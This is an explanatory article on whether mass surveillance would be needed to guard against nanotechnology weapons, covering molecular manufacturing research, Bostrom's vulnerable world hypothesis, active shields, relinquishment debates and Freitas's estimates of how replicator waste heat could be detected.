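# Pervasive surveillance as a proposed safeguard against nanotechnology weapons

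## Nanotechnology weapons and the proposal to watch everyone

Molecular manufacturing is a hypothetical way of building products by placing molecules with atomic precision. Nobody can yet do it on a useful scale, and some chemists doubt anybody ever will. Since the 1980s, writers who expect it to succeed have worried that machines able to make almost anything could also make weapons, and might one day be cheap enough for a household. Some have argued that if almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction, the only reliable protection would be to watch what everyone does. Others, including the engineer who first raised the danger, thought such surveillance might be about as bad as the weapons.

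### Molecular manufacturing and today's nanotechnology

Most of what is now called "nanotechnology" is the science of small particles, thin coatings, fine fibres and advanced transistors. The surveillance proposal concerns only molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, in which machinery guided by digital data would join molecular building blocks into a planned structure. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea widely known in 1986 with the book *Engines of Creation*. In a letter for the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that researchers on particles and coatings adopted the fashionable word "nanotechnology" and then found the public expecting machines the researchers could not deliver. Umbrello and Baum (2018) point out in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that the nanotechnology community has since played down the original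 idea in favour of more modest aims.

One of two imagined machines that recur in the debate is the nanofactory, a hypothetical desktop machine that makes finished products by molecular manufacturing. Drexler estimates that a ten-kilogram nanofactory could turn simple chemicals costing about a dollar a kilogram into ten kilograms of laptops, medical devices, solar sheeting or other products within hours. Like a computer, it would be general-purpose, and the design file would determine what it made.

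A replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from surrounding materials, as a bacterium does. In 1986 Drexler assumed that molecular manufacturing would rely on microscopic replicators, and warned that a tough, omnivorous kind could outcompete real bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. Popular writers called this "gray goo". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas prefers "global ecophagy", which means eating the environment worldwide. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) defines it as the rapid conversion of living matter into copies of the machines.

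Drexler later dropped the assumption because he concluded that microscopic replicators would be needlessly complicated and inefficient for manufacturing. A runaway replicator is therefore unlikely to arise from an industrial accident. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book that Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit in 1991, compares the idea to a car going feral and refuelling itself from tree sap. The book's chapter on the subject, which the Foresight Institute hosts online as *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, concludes that the chief danger is deliberate abuse.

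A nanofactory would be dangerous in such hands even if it never made a replicator, because it could make more familiar weapons in large numbers. A nanofactory that produces its own weight in hours could presumably also make a second nanofactory, unless its designers had prevented it. If the number of nanofactories doubled once a day, one would become about a thousand in ten days.

### The state of the technology in 2026

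No nanofactory exists. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field at an early stage. It reports that researchers have folded DNA into designed shapes and built circuit elements on silicon, and it identifies scaling up as the main barrier. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic retrospective, calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

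The work closest to Drexler's idea comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the company's researchers placed carbon on silicon two atoms at a time. Freitas, a leading writer on the dangers of the technology, is a co-author. Each pair of atoms starts at the tip of an upright molecule, under a protective iodine atom. The researchers clear a target site on a facing silicon surface, strip off the iodine, and bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond forms. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon usually stays on the target. They do this under a scanning tunnelling microscope at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero.

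Single placements succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The hardest step, lengthening a carbon chain beside another chain, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms. The ten kilograms of carbon that Drexler expects a desktop machine to produce in hours contain about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms. Reliability is also far short of what such a machine would need. If each placement succeeds independently 93 per cent of the time, a run of ten will be faultless about half the time, and a run of a hundred will be faultless less than once in a thousand tries.

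In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report better figures for removing atoms. They designed a molecule that removed a silicon atom in all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms long. They also removed a stray atom left by a faulty step, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. They describe the method as a prerequisite for "eventual" manufactured products.

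Automation may speed up such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. A nanofactory would still need far more advanced machinery. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) sets out a sequence that begins with demonstrations using large instruments. The later stages, none of which has been reached, are microscopic assemblers, then smaller ones, and eventually vast numbers of nanoscale machines working in parallel.

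Researchers also dispute whether molecular assemblers can be built. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. Defenders answer that the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, already does something similar when it follows coded instructions to join one molecular unit to the next.

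The Ottawa results answer Smalley's objection about stickiness for one reaction on one kind of surface. By the team's calculations, carbon binds slightly more strongly to the tool than to the target, yet it let go of the tool in most attempts. Whether machines could carry out many different reactions, quickly and almost without error, remains open. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006, in words Drexler quotes, that such performance could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and that conclusion is still fair twenty years later.

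### Why nuclear-style controls might fail

The case for surveillance starts with a comparison to nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope a bomb requires, and separating it takes an industrial plant. Inspectors can therefore focus on a few sites and measure the material by weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, enough that it cannot rule out a bomb.

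Inspectors could not control molecular manufacturing by counting scarce materials, because its raw materials would be common. Drexler observes that a destructive replicator could consist of a single speck of ordinary elements. Drawing a legal line would also be hard, because modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small steps, each with medical or commercial value, and no step is an obvious place to stop.

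The workplaces could also be small and easy to hide. Reactors and missile forces are large, so even imperfect inspection limits the size of a secret arsenal and the damage it can do. Replicators copy themselves, so the amount hidden at the start doesn't limit the eventual harm. Drexler doubted that anyone could ever be sure about every laboratory, or about "some hacker in a basement".

A nanofactory would work from digital instructions, which people can copy and send almost for free. A stolen blueprint might be nearly all that someone with a general-purpose nanofactory needed to build a weapon, whereas someone who stole a nuclear weapon design would still have most of the work to do, including obtaining fissile material. The Foresight Institute chapter predicts that molecular manufacturing would cut the time between a working weapons prototype and mass production to days. It also predicts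 that if anyone were free to build anything, then as designs accumulated somebody would eventually assemble a dangerous replicator and release it, "if only out of sheer spite".

Drexler thought that verifying a ban between states would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories closely and constantly. Applying the same standard to private citizens, any of whom might own the equipment, would mean surveillance of the whole population.

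The comparison has a weak point. As the 1991 book notes, nerve gas is not especially difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it by then. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which was still very far from destroying a city. Access to ingredients has not been enough to cause a catastrophe; skill, organisation and motive have mattered too. The argument for watching everyone depends on a nanofactory that ordinary people could obtain and that would replace most of the skill. Present equipment meets neither condition. It consists of cryogenic microscopes and custom-made molecules in the hands of specialists, and a government could probably keep track of it.

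### How the proposal developed

Drexler brought universal surveillance into this debate in 1986 as something to avoid. He argued that secrecy and restricted machines could only delay the independent development of dangerous replicators, and that only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent it indefinitely. He thought such policing would be roughly as dangerous as the replicators if anything like a modern government ran it. He also foresaw that states could use molecular manufacturing to fill the human environment with miniature surveillance devices, and use AI that understands speech to listen to everyone without employing half the population as listeners. He preferred active shields, defensive systems that would automatically detect and stop dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria.

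*Unbounding the Future* took a more even-handed view in 1991. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, a sensible policy has to balance the risk that private people will abuse the technology against the risk that governments will abuse both the technology and the power to regulate it. Cheap manufacturing would make surveillance equipment cheap, and more surveillance could reduce some dangers, but "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". The passage doesn't explain how to strike this balance, but it does point to a difficulty: nanotechnology would make mass surveillance affordable as well as making it look necessary. Umbrello and Baum later called the net effect of molecular manufacturing on surveillance ambiguous, and Shvydun and colleagues expect it to depend on the country, since the same tiny sensors could deter a bioterrorist or keep a totalitarian regime in power.

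In 1998 the science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin published *The Transparent Society*, a book more about cameras and databases than nanotechnology. It proposed that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as well as be watched. In 2000 Freitas published a technical paper on global ecophagy that recommended monitoring the environment for replicators.

These lines of thought met in March 2006, when the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit research and advocacy group, brought out eleven essays in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. The group's announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), lists Freitas on whether molecular manufacturing is too dangerous to allow, Brin on the range of possible futures, and Tom Cowper on policing. It also predicts that the technology will yield far more powerful weapons and, in the same phrase, tools of surveillance.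 Freitas took up the danger of tyranny in a further essay that year, *What Price Freedom?*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later extended the argument beyond nanotechnology, so his version does not depend on Drexler having been right about chemistry. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a working paper in 2018 and a journal article in 2019, asks what civilization would have to do if a technology of any kind made mass destruction easy. It considers preventive policing backed by near-total surveillance as one answer.

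### The questions to settle

The first question is whether surveillance is needed at all, or whether a milder measure, such as restricting what the machines can make, would be enough. If milder measures would fail, the next question is whether to watch people, equipment, raw materials, or the environment in which a replicator might appear. It also matters who does the watching. Brin's answer is everyone, which differs greatly from a single monitoring centre. A centre would have to pick out a handful of plotters among billions of people without overwhelming its staff with false alarms. Engineers might be able to limit what the watchers learn about everybody else. The loss of civil liberties depends partly on how far they can do this, and people would bear that loss every day, whether or not an attack ever came. The gravest risk is that a government equipped to prevent every forbidden act would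 use the same equipment to make itself impossible to remove. Many of these questions have since returned in the governance of artificial intelligence, where it matters which parts of the old argument still hold.

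## Whether anything short of surveillance would be enough

Watching everybody would take away so much freedom that it is worth considering only if milder measures would fail. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the fullest argument that they would, but that argument is about technology in general and applies to nanotechnology only with some extra assumptions.

### The urn of inventions

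Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

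Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows what a black ball would be like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that a bomb had turned out to need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the US government, it might close every university physics department. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out the reason and tell a friend or publish it in protest. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. The government could then try to remove the ingredients by banning glass and seizing batteries, but scraps and hidden stocks would last for years,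 and in the meantime people would destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects such a state to end up with paid informers, frequent police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

The energy needed for an explosion does not rule out such a world. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nuclear weapons are rare mainly because their materials are hard to make, and nobody knew that in advance.

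The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that will very probably lead to the devastation of civilization, unless the world has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know how bad the alternative must be before drastic changes in government become reasonable.

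The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
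- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

### One person in a million

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization. Surveillance of individuals matters most for this type. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have incentives to use weapons that could devastate civilization, for instance because whoever strikes first will survive. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each gain from doing a little harm and the total is ruinous, as in a much worse version of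 global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilization by accident.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. These people would not need to work together. To kill 15 per cent of humanity, they would each have to kill 150,000 people on average, which is close to the higher estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima. If only one in a hundred succeeded, those 80 would have to kill 15 million each.

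The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom gives the example of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably escape destruction. If they can instead produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilization to end within a few years, because one successful team would be enough.

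The figure of one in a million is a guess. Bostrom supports it with the observation that in any large population somebody will do almost anything, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, but he offers no count of such people.

### The alternatives Bostrom rejects

Giving up technological development would mean stopping inventive work everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour abandoning particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to be developed before the dangerous ones they protect against. That could gain time, but it offers no lasting protection if attack stays easier than defence.

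Changing people's motives would do little about a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The number might be one, a hundred or several thousand, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely.

An example shows how such a figure is calculated. Suppose the residual is 8,000 people and the number of attackers required is between 1 and 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the residual to 4,000 then prevents disaster only if the technology requires more than 4,000 attackers, which has a probability of log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 7.7 per cent. To halve the risk, a government would have to cut the residual by about 99 per cent, to roughly 90 people.

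Motives matter more while a technology is still difficult to use. If only specialists in one kind of laboratory could turn it into a weapon, screening the staff might prevent its misuse for several years.

Secrecy can fail because other people can make the same discovery, as Szilard's imaginary case shows. It also fails as soon as one person who knows the secret publishes it, which becomes more likely as more people learn it. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

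Controlling materials works when a weapon needs something scarce, like plutonium, but not when it can be made from something as common as glass. Deterrence works on people who care what happens to them, and the "apocalyptic residual" are by definition the people who don't care enough to be deterred. A state could catch every attacker afterwards and still lose its cities. Voluntary caution also has little effect, because a careful laboratory cannot stop a careless one or a malicious individual.

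These eliminations leave Bostrom with stronger global governance and preventive policing, which means stopping prohibited acts before they happen. He argues that to do this reliably, states would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. His extreme illustration is the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a device that streams sound and video for AI to interpret.

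An argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete and each one fails by itself. Bostrom shows convincingly that none of these measures would handle every possible black ball, but not that a combination of them would fail against a particular one. A society worried about nanotechnology needs protection only from that technology, so a partial measure that happens to suit it could be enough.

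### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom thinks it could be fatal to wait until a black ball comes into view before setting up mass surveillance, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning might be very short. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger is explaining how anyone could use the result for mass killing. Governments would have days or hours to respond. International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though everybody accepted that nuclear war was a real danger.

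A state could build the surveillance capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. Bostrom concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler uses a system built for limited purposes to exert full control. He thinks the risk might still be worth taking, partly because a system designed calmly may be safer than one improvised in a panic.

Even so, he does not recommend mass surveillance outright. He calls his case *pro tanto*, a philosopher's term for a reason that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh. He says its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also admits that he says almost nothing about the possible downsides. Anyone who thinks the hypothesis improbable, or tyranny very likely, can accept his argument and still reject the system.

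### How well nanotechnology fits the argument

Bostrom mentions atomically precise manufacturing as a possible source of a Type-2a vulnerability, alongside biological weapons, drone swarms and artificial intelligence. If a rival could build a new arsenal within days, a government might attack before that happened. In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes, Chris Phoenix and Drexler similarly placed the danger under "military competition and arms control", because they thought weapon systems would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment.

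Domestic surveillance does not address this danger, because a government that can see everything inside its borders can still attack its neighbour. Bostrom suggests that stronger social control may even have made past wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that its overall effect would be harmful without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

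Nanoweapons become a Type-1 problem only if several further conditions hold. Private individuals must be able to get nanofactories that can make weapons. If nanofactories could make only approved products, that would remove the danger for as long as the restriction held. Weapon designs must also be available to people who could not create the designs themselves. The weapons must do enough damage for a few thousand attackers, or far fewer, to reach Bostrom's threshold. Finally, defenders must be unable to stop the attacks.

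The need for a design is a bigger obstacle for replicators than for ordinary weapons. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas quotes, lists five capabilities that a destructive replicator would have to combine in one tiny package: moving about, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, breaking down whatever it found into usable ingredients, and building copies. The small fabricators inside a nanofactory do only the building, and they stop working once removed. Someone who owned a nanofactory would therefore still need to do substantial engineering to design a replicator.

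But one skilled designer might be enough to supply people who lack the skill. Freitas draws on the journalist Clive Thompson's reporting about computer viruses. In 2004 Thompson visited an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator online. Thompson entered a name for the virus and chose what damage it should do, and the generator produced a working file. He found that elite virus writers typically published their code but didn't spread the viruses themselves. The people who did were often "script kiddies", beginners who barely understood the code. If nanofactories were as common as computers, the same division of labour could give replicators to people who could never have designed one.

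A replicator would then resemble Bostrom's pathogen, because a single release could be enough to devastate civilization. Drones or explosives from a nanofactory would be more like his bombs, which would take many attackers to do the same damage. The case for watching everyone is therefore much stronger if replicators are practical weapons than if nanofactories only make familiar weapons cheaper.

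Bostrom's argument about timing is weaker here than in his example of the blogger. Somebody would have to develop a nanofactory before anyone could misuse it. Drexler described the danger forty years ago, and researchers are still placing carbon two atoms at a time. This long warning could end quickly, since one nanofactory could make others and a design could spread in hours. But governments know roughly which machine to look out for, so they have less reason to build a general surveillance system now.

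### Defence as an alternative

If defenders could stop nanoweapons cheaply, nobody would need to watch every potential attacker. In Bostrom's framework, a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. Drexler hoped to achieve that with active shields, deployed throughout the environment before an attack. Because these shields would search for machines rather than plotters, they could in principle work without anyone knowing what people said or did at home.

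A shield would have to act fast. If a replicator copied itself every hour, a delay of one day would multiply the number of replicators by about 17 million. The shield could not wait for a committee to approve each response, so people would have to trust it to decide by itself what to destroy.

This alarmed Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy described Drexler's proposal as an immune system for the biosphere and objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. A shield that mistook living things for replicators could destroy the biosphere, and Joy believed that nothing could prevent this. He also doubted that anyone could build such shields in time. The novelist John Robert Marlow, writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004), likewise called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He devised an alternative,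 the "superswarm option", but offered it only for discussion and called it insane in its own way.

Joy preferred what he called relinquishment, in which societies would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent he cited the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, and the 1972 treaty that banned them. The precedent is a poor one because the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

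Relinquishment would also require surveillance. Joy acknowledged that because nanotechnology has no clear line between commercial and military uses, enforcement would require verification "on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as in laboratories and factories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. His proposal would mostly shift the monitoring from potential weapon builders to potential researchers.

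Freitas replies that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. He expects attempts to block the research to fail, and to slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. The world would then face new weapons without the defences the responsible groups would have developed. He quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who notes that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later fell on London. The example shows that a national ban does not bind other countries, but the missiles came about seventy years after the ban, so it is weak evidence that the ban caused the outcome.

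Freitas believes that effective defences against replicators are feasible but would take a great deal of work. He compares them to fire protection, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers and sprinklers to fleets of aircraft for forest fires. His confidence seems to have slipped a little. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) predicted that the emergency response to nanotechnology accidents "will be equally effective", but in the version Freitas published two years later, it "may be equally effective". The comparison suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers can look for ways around the defences.

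The immune system is a better guide, since it faces opponents that adapt. Bostrom (1997) asked on a mailing list whether anyone had studied active shields as a defence against an enemy with nanotechnology. The futurist Anders Sandberg answered that natural immune systems do fairly well but use a lot of energy. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Animals can tolerate imperfect immune systems because the species survives when some individuals die. There is only one planet, so if a shield for all of it missed a replicator or attacked healthy life, the failure could be final.

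Joy's claim that nothing could prevent an autoimmune disaster is too strong. Engineers could test a shield on a small scale, limit what it attacks, or make devices that cannot copy themselves. Freitas is more convincing about relinquishment, because a ban that stopped only law-abiding researchers would leave everyone else exposed. But his own plan still includes monitoring. He wants to ban the most dangerous kinds of system and regulate the rest, and because criminals will break the rules, he also wants more monitoring for early detection, with defences ready in advance. Defence could greatly reduce the need to watch people if replicators were the main threat, but its value against everything else a nanofactory could make is much less clear. A shield designed to spot replicators might not recognise a poison or a small drone made in an ordinary nanofactory.

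### Doubts about the hypothesis itself

Very few people want a global catastrophe. Most terrorists want territory, political change or revenge on a particular enemy, and the collapse of civilization would defeat most of those aims. Governments can bargain with some of these terrorists and deter others. Groups that want to end the world for its own sake are much rarer and probably less capable.

This is a good reason not to be alarmed by technologies that remain fairly hard to use. It is a weaker reply to easy nukes, because each attacker would only need to want to destroy one city. Some groups have also had the motive. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. They failed largely because the weapons were hard to obtain and use, and a Type-1 technology would remove that obstacle.

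In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes a society more totalitarian, radicalises more people and so increases the danger it was supposed to reduce. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their victims and followers.

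The mechanism is believable, but a novel is poor evidence of how often it happens. Bostrom's reasoning about unknown numbers of attackers also limits the mechanism's importance. If halving the residual cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, doubling it should add only about 8 per cent. Surveillance would have to create many times more would-be destroyers before this effect outweighed the benefit of a system that stopped most attacks. If the system worked badly, a much smaller increase would be enough.

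It is also unclear whether dangerous abilities will inevitably spread to small groups. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had them. Bostrom partly credits treaties, but he thinks the main reason is that fissile material happens to be hard to make. The next dangerous technology may not require anything so hard to make.

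Nielsen adds that how ruinous a technology is depends on the world around it. A pathogen's danger depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is easier to live with in a society that has fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. A weapon that would devastate the world of 2026 might do limited damage in a later world with better defences. Nielsen also imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fires never start naturally. Its inhabitants would not know that fire was possible until they learned enough chemistry to light one, and it might then spread across the planet. He has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilization could feel safe only because it was ignorant of the danger.

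A related argument is that if omnivorous replicators were possible, evolution would already have produced one, and we would not be here. Nielsen finds a flaw in similar arguments about nuclear weapons and exotic states of matter, and it also applies to replicators. Natural processes have produced, at random, only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms, but an engineer who understands the subject can search in the right place. The long survival of the biosphere is therefore reassuring about accidents, but much less so about deliberate design.

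Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as too random. He argues that technologies build on one another in ways experts can study, so researchers could map the possibilities, identify the "black balls" and avoid developing them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail, while the owner sees only thousands of components. He offers the idea as an addition to Bostrom's policies, not a refutation. Molecular manufacturing is an encouraging example, because Drexler identified its dangers decades before anyone could build the machines.

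But a map of possible weapons could also help people make them. Nielsen compares some dangerous ideas to demons in folk tales that appear when someone speaks their true name. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor once told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design, and the public was safe only because he had no plutonium. A useful map would have to identify dangers early enough to control the necessary equipment, and do so without revealing too much about how to use it.

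Finally, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove the hypothesis. A black ball need only appear "at some point", so no number of safe centuries would be enough. Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the order in which societies reach them. Even if someone invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity, that would not prove that such an outcome had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without defending it.

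Governments often have to judge how plausible an untestable claim is and act on that judgement. But the strength of Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody can reliably estimate that. Nielsen takes the danger seriously and still finds it "not at all clear" that the benefits of Bostrom's remedy would outweigh its drawbacks. He suspects that there are other solutions, but does not yet know which is the most promising.

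Narrower claims are easier to check. People can find out whether anyone has built a nanofactory, who owns the instruments that might lead to one, whether its safeguards hold, and whether defences against replicators work in trials. Bostrom himself suggests that a government might sensibly start with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. For biology, he lists better tracking of key materials and equipment, background checks on laboratory staff and stricter checks on customers. He warns that these measures may protect only temporarily and will cover only some cases. In 2026, similar measures for molecular manufacturing would cover nearly everyone who could contribute to a weapon, without surveillance of the rest of the population.

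## Choosing what to watch

To detect a nanotechnology weapon, inspectors could watch the environment where a replicator would feed, the factories that could build the weapon, the designs and materials a factory needs, or the behaviour of the person who wants it. These targets differ in what inspectors could detect, how early a warning would come, and how much of ordinary life inspectors would see.

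| Target | Possible signals | When they appear | Intrusion on private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Waste heat, unusual gases, stray replicators | After release | Slight for satellites, severe for sensors inside homes or bodies |
| Factories | Requests for unapproved products, tampering, lost connections | Just before or during manufacture | Moderate: a record of everything people make |
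| Designs and materials | Unapproved files, orders for controlled ingredients | Before manufacture | Moderate for ingredients, greater if inspectors read private files |
| People | Conversations, purchases, experiments | Possibly as early as the planning stage | Severe |

Earlier warning generally requires the watchers to know more about people who have done nothing wrong, so it matters what the less intrusive methods can achieve.

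### The heat of runaway replicators

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how fast replicators could consume the biosphere and whether anyone would notice in time. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to feed on living things would contain about 70 million atoms and need perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Unchecked, its descendants could in theory consume the biosphere in about three hours.

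Heat would slow them down. Drexler had estimated that building with carbon-rich materials would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, in designs that made no special effort to save energy. Freitas puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting the whole of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, Freitas could calculate the shortest time the replicators would need if the planet was to stay below a chosen temperature:

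t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the waste heat, R the Earth's radius, and T the chosen surface temperature in kelvin. ε is how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, and S is the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that arrive as sunlight. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the planet can shed heat beyond what the sun supplies.

If the replicators warmed the Earth by about 4°C, they would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or some 20 months, to finish. They could finish in about four months if the average temperature rose to 27°C, and in about 12 days if it rose to the boiling point of water. Freitas chose 4°C as roughly the change that climatologists would notice immediately. That is a cautious choice, since they routinely measure changes of a tenth of a degree.

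So replicators would have to consume the biosphere slowly to avoid becoming conspicuously hot. Very slow ones might make no progress at all, since Freitas estimates that natural regrowth could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year. He concludes that vigilant monitoring would detect every case he examined early enough for a defence.

### Finney's objections

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a futurist mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the paper's numbers but disagreed with its conclusion. He called the 20-month case absurd because it supposes that replicators could consume most of the living world while people waited for temperatures to rise. He argued that somebody would notice the loss of New York first. Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the online version of the paper, agreed and replied that the figure was only meant to define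 a limit.

In a more realistic case, the paper lets replicators multiply freely until heat begins to restrict them. By then they amount to only 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. Finney pointed out that the seven months depends on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, which describes machines designed without regard to waste heat. The designer of a stealthy weapon would want to limit that heat. Plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the last 17 doublings would take three weeks, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory.

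Bradbury answered that early machines would be less efficient than organisms that had evolved for billions of years. He also knew of no evidence that a process could save that much energy and still be fast. His argument reasonably supports the figure for early replicators but offers little reassurance about later ones, which a monitoring system would also have to handle.

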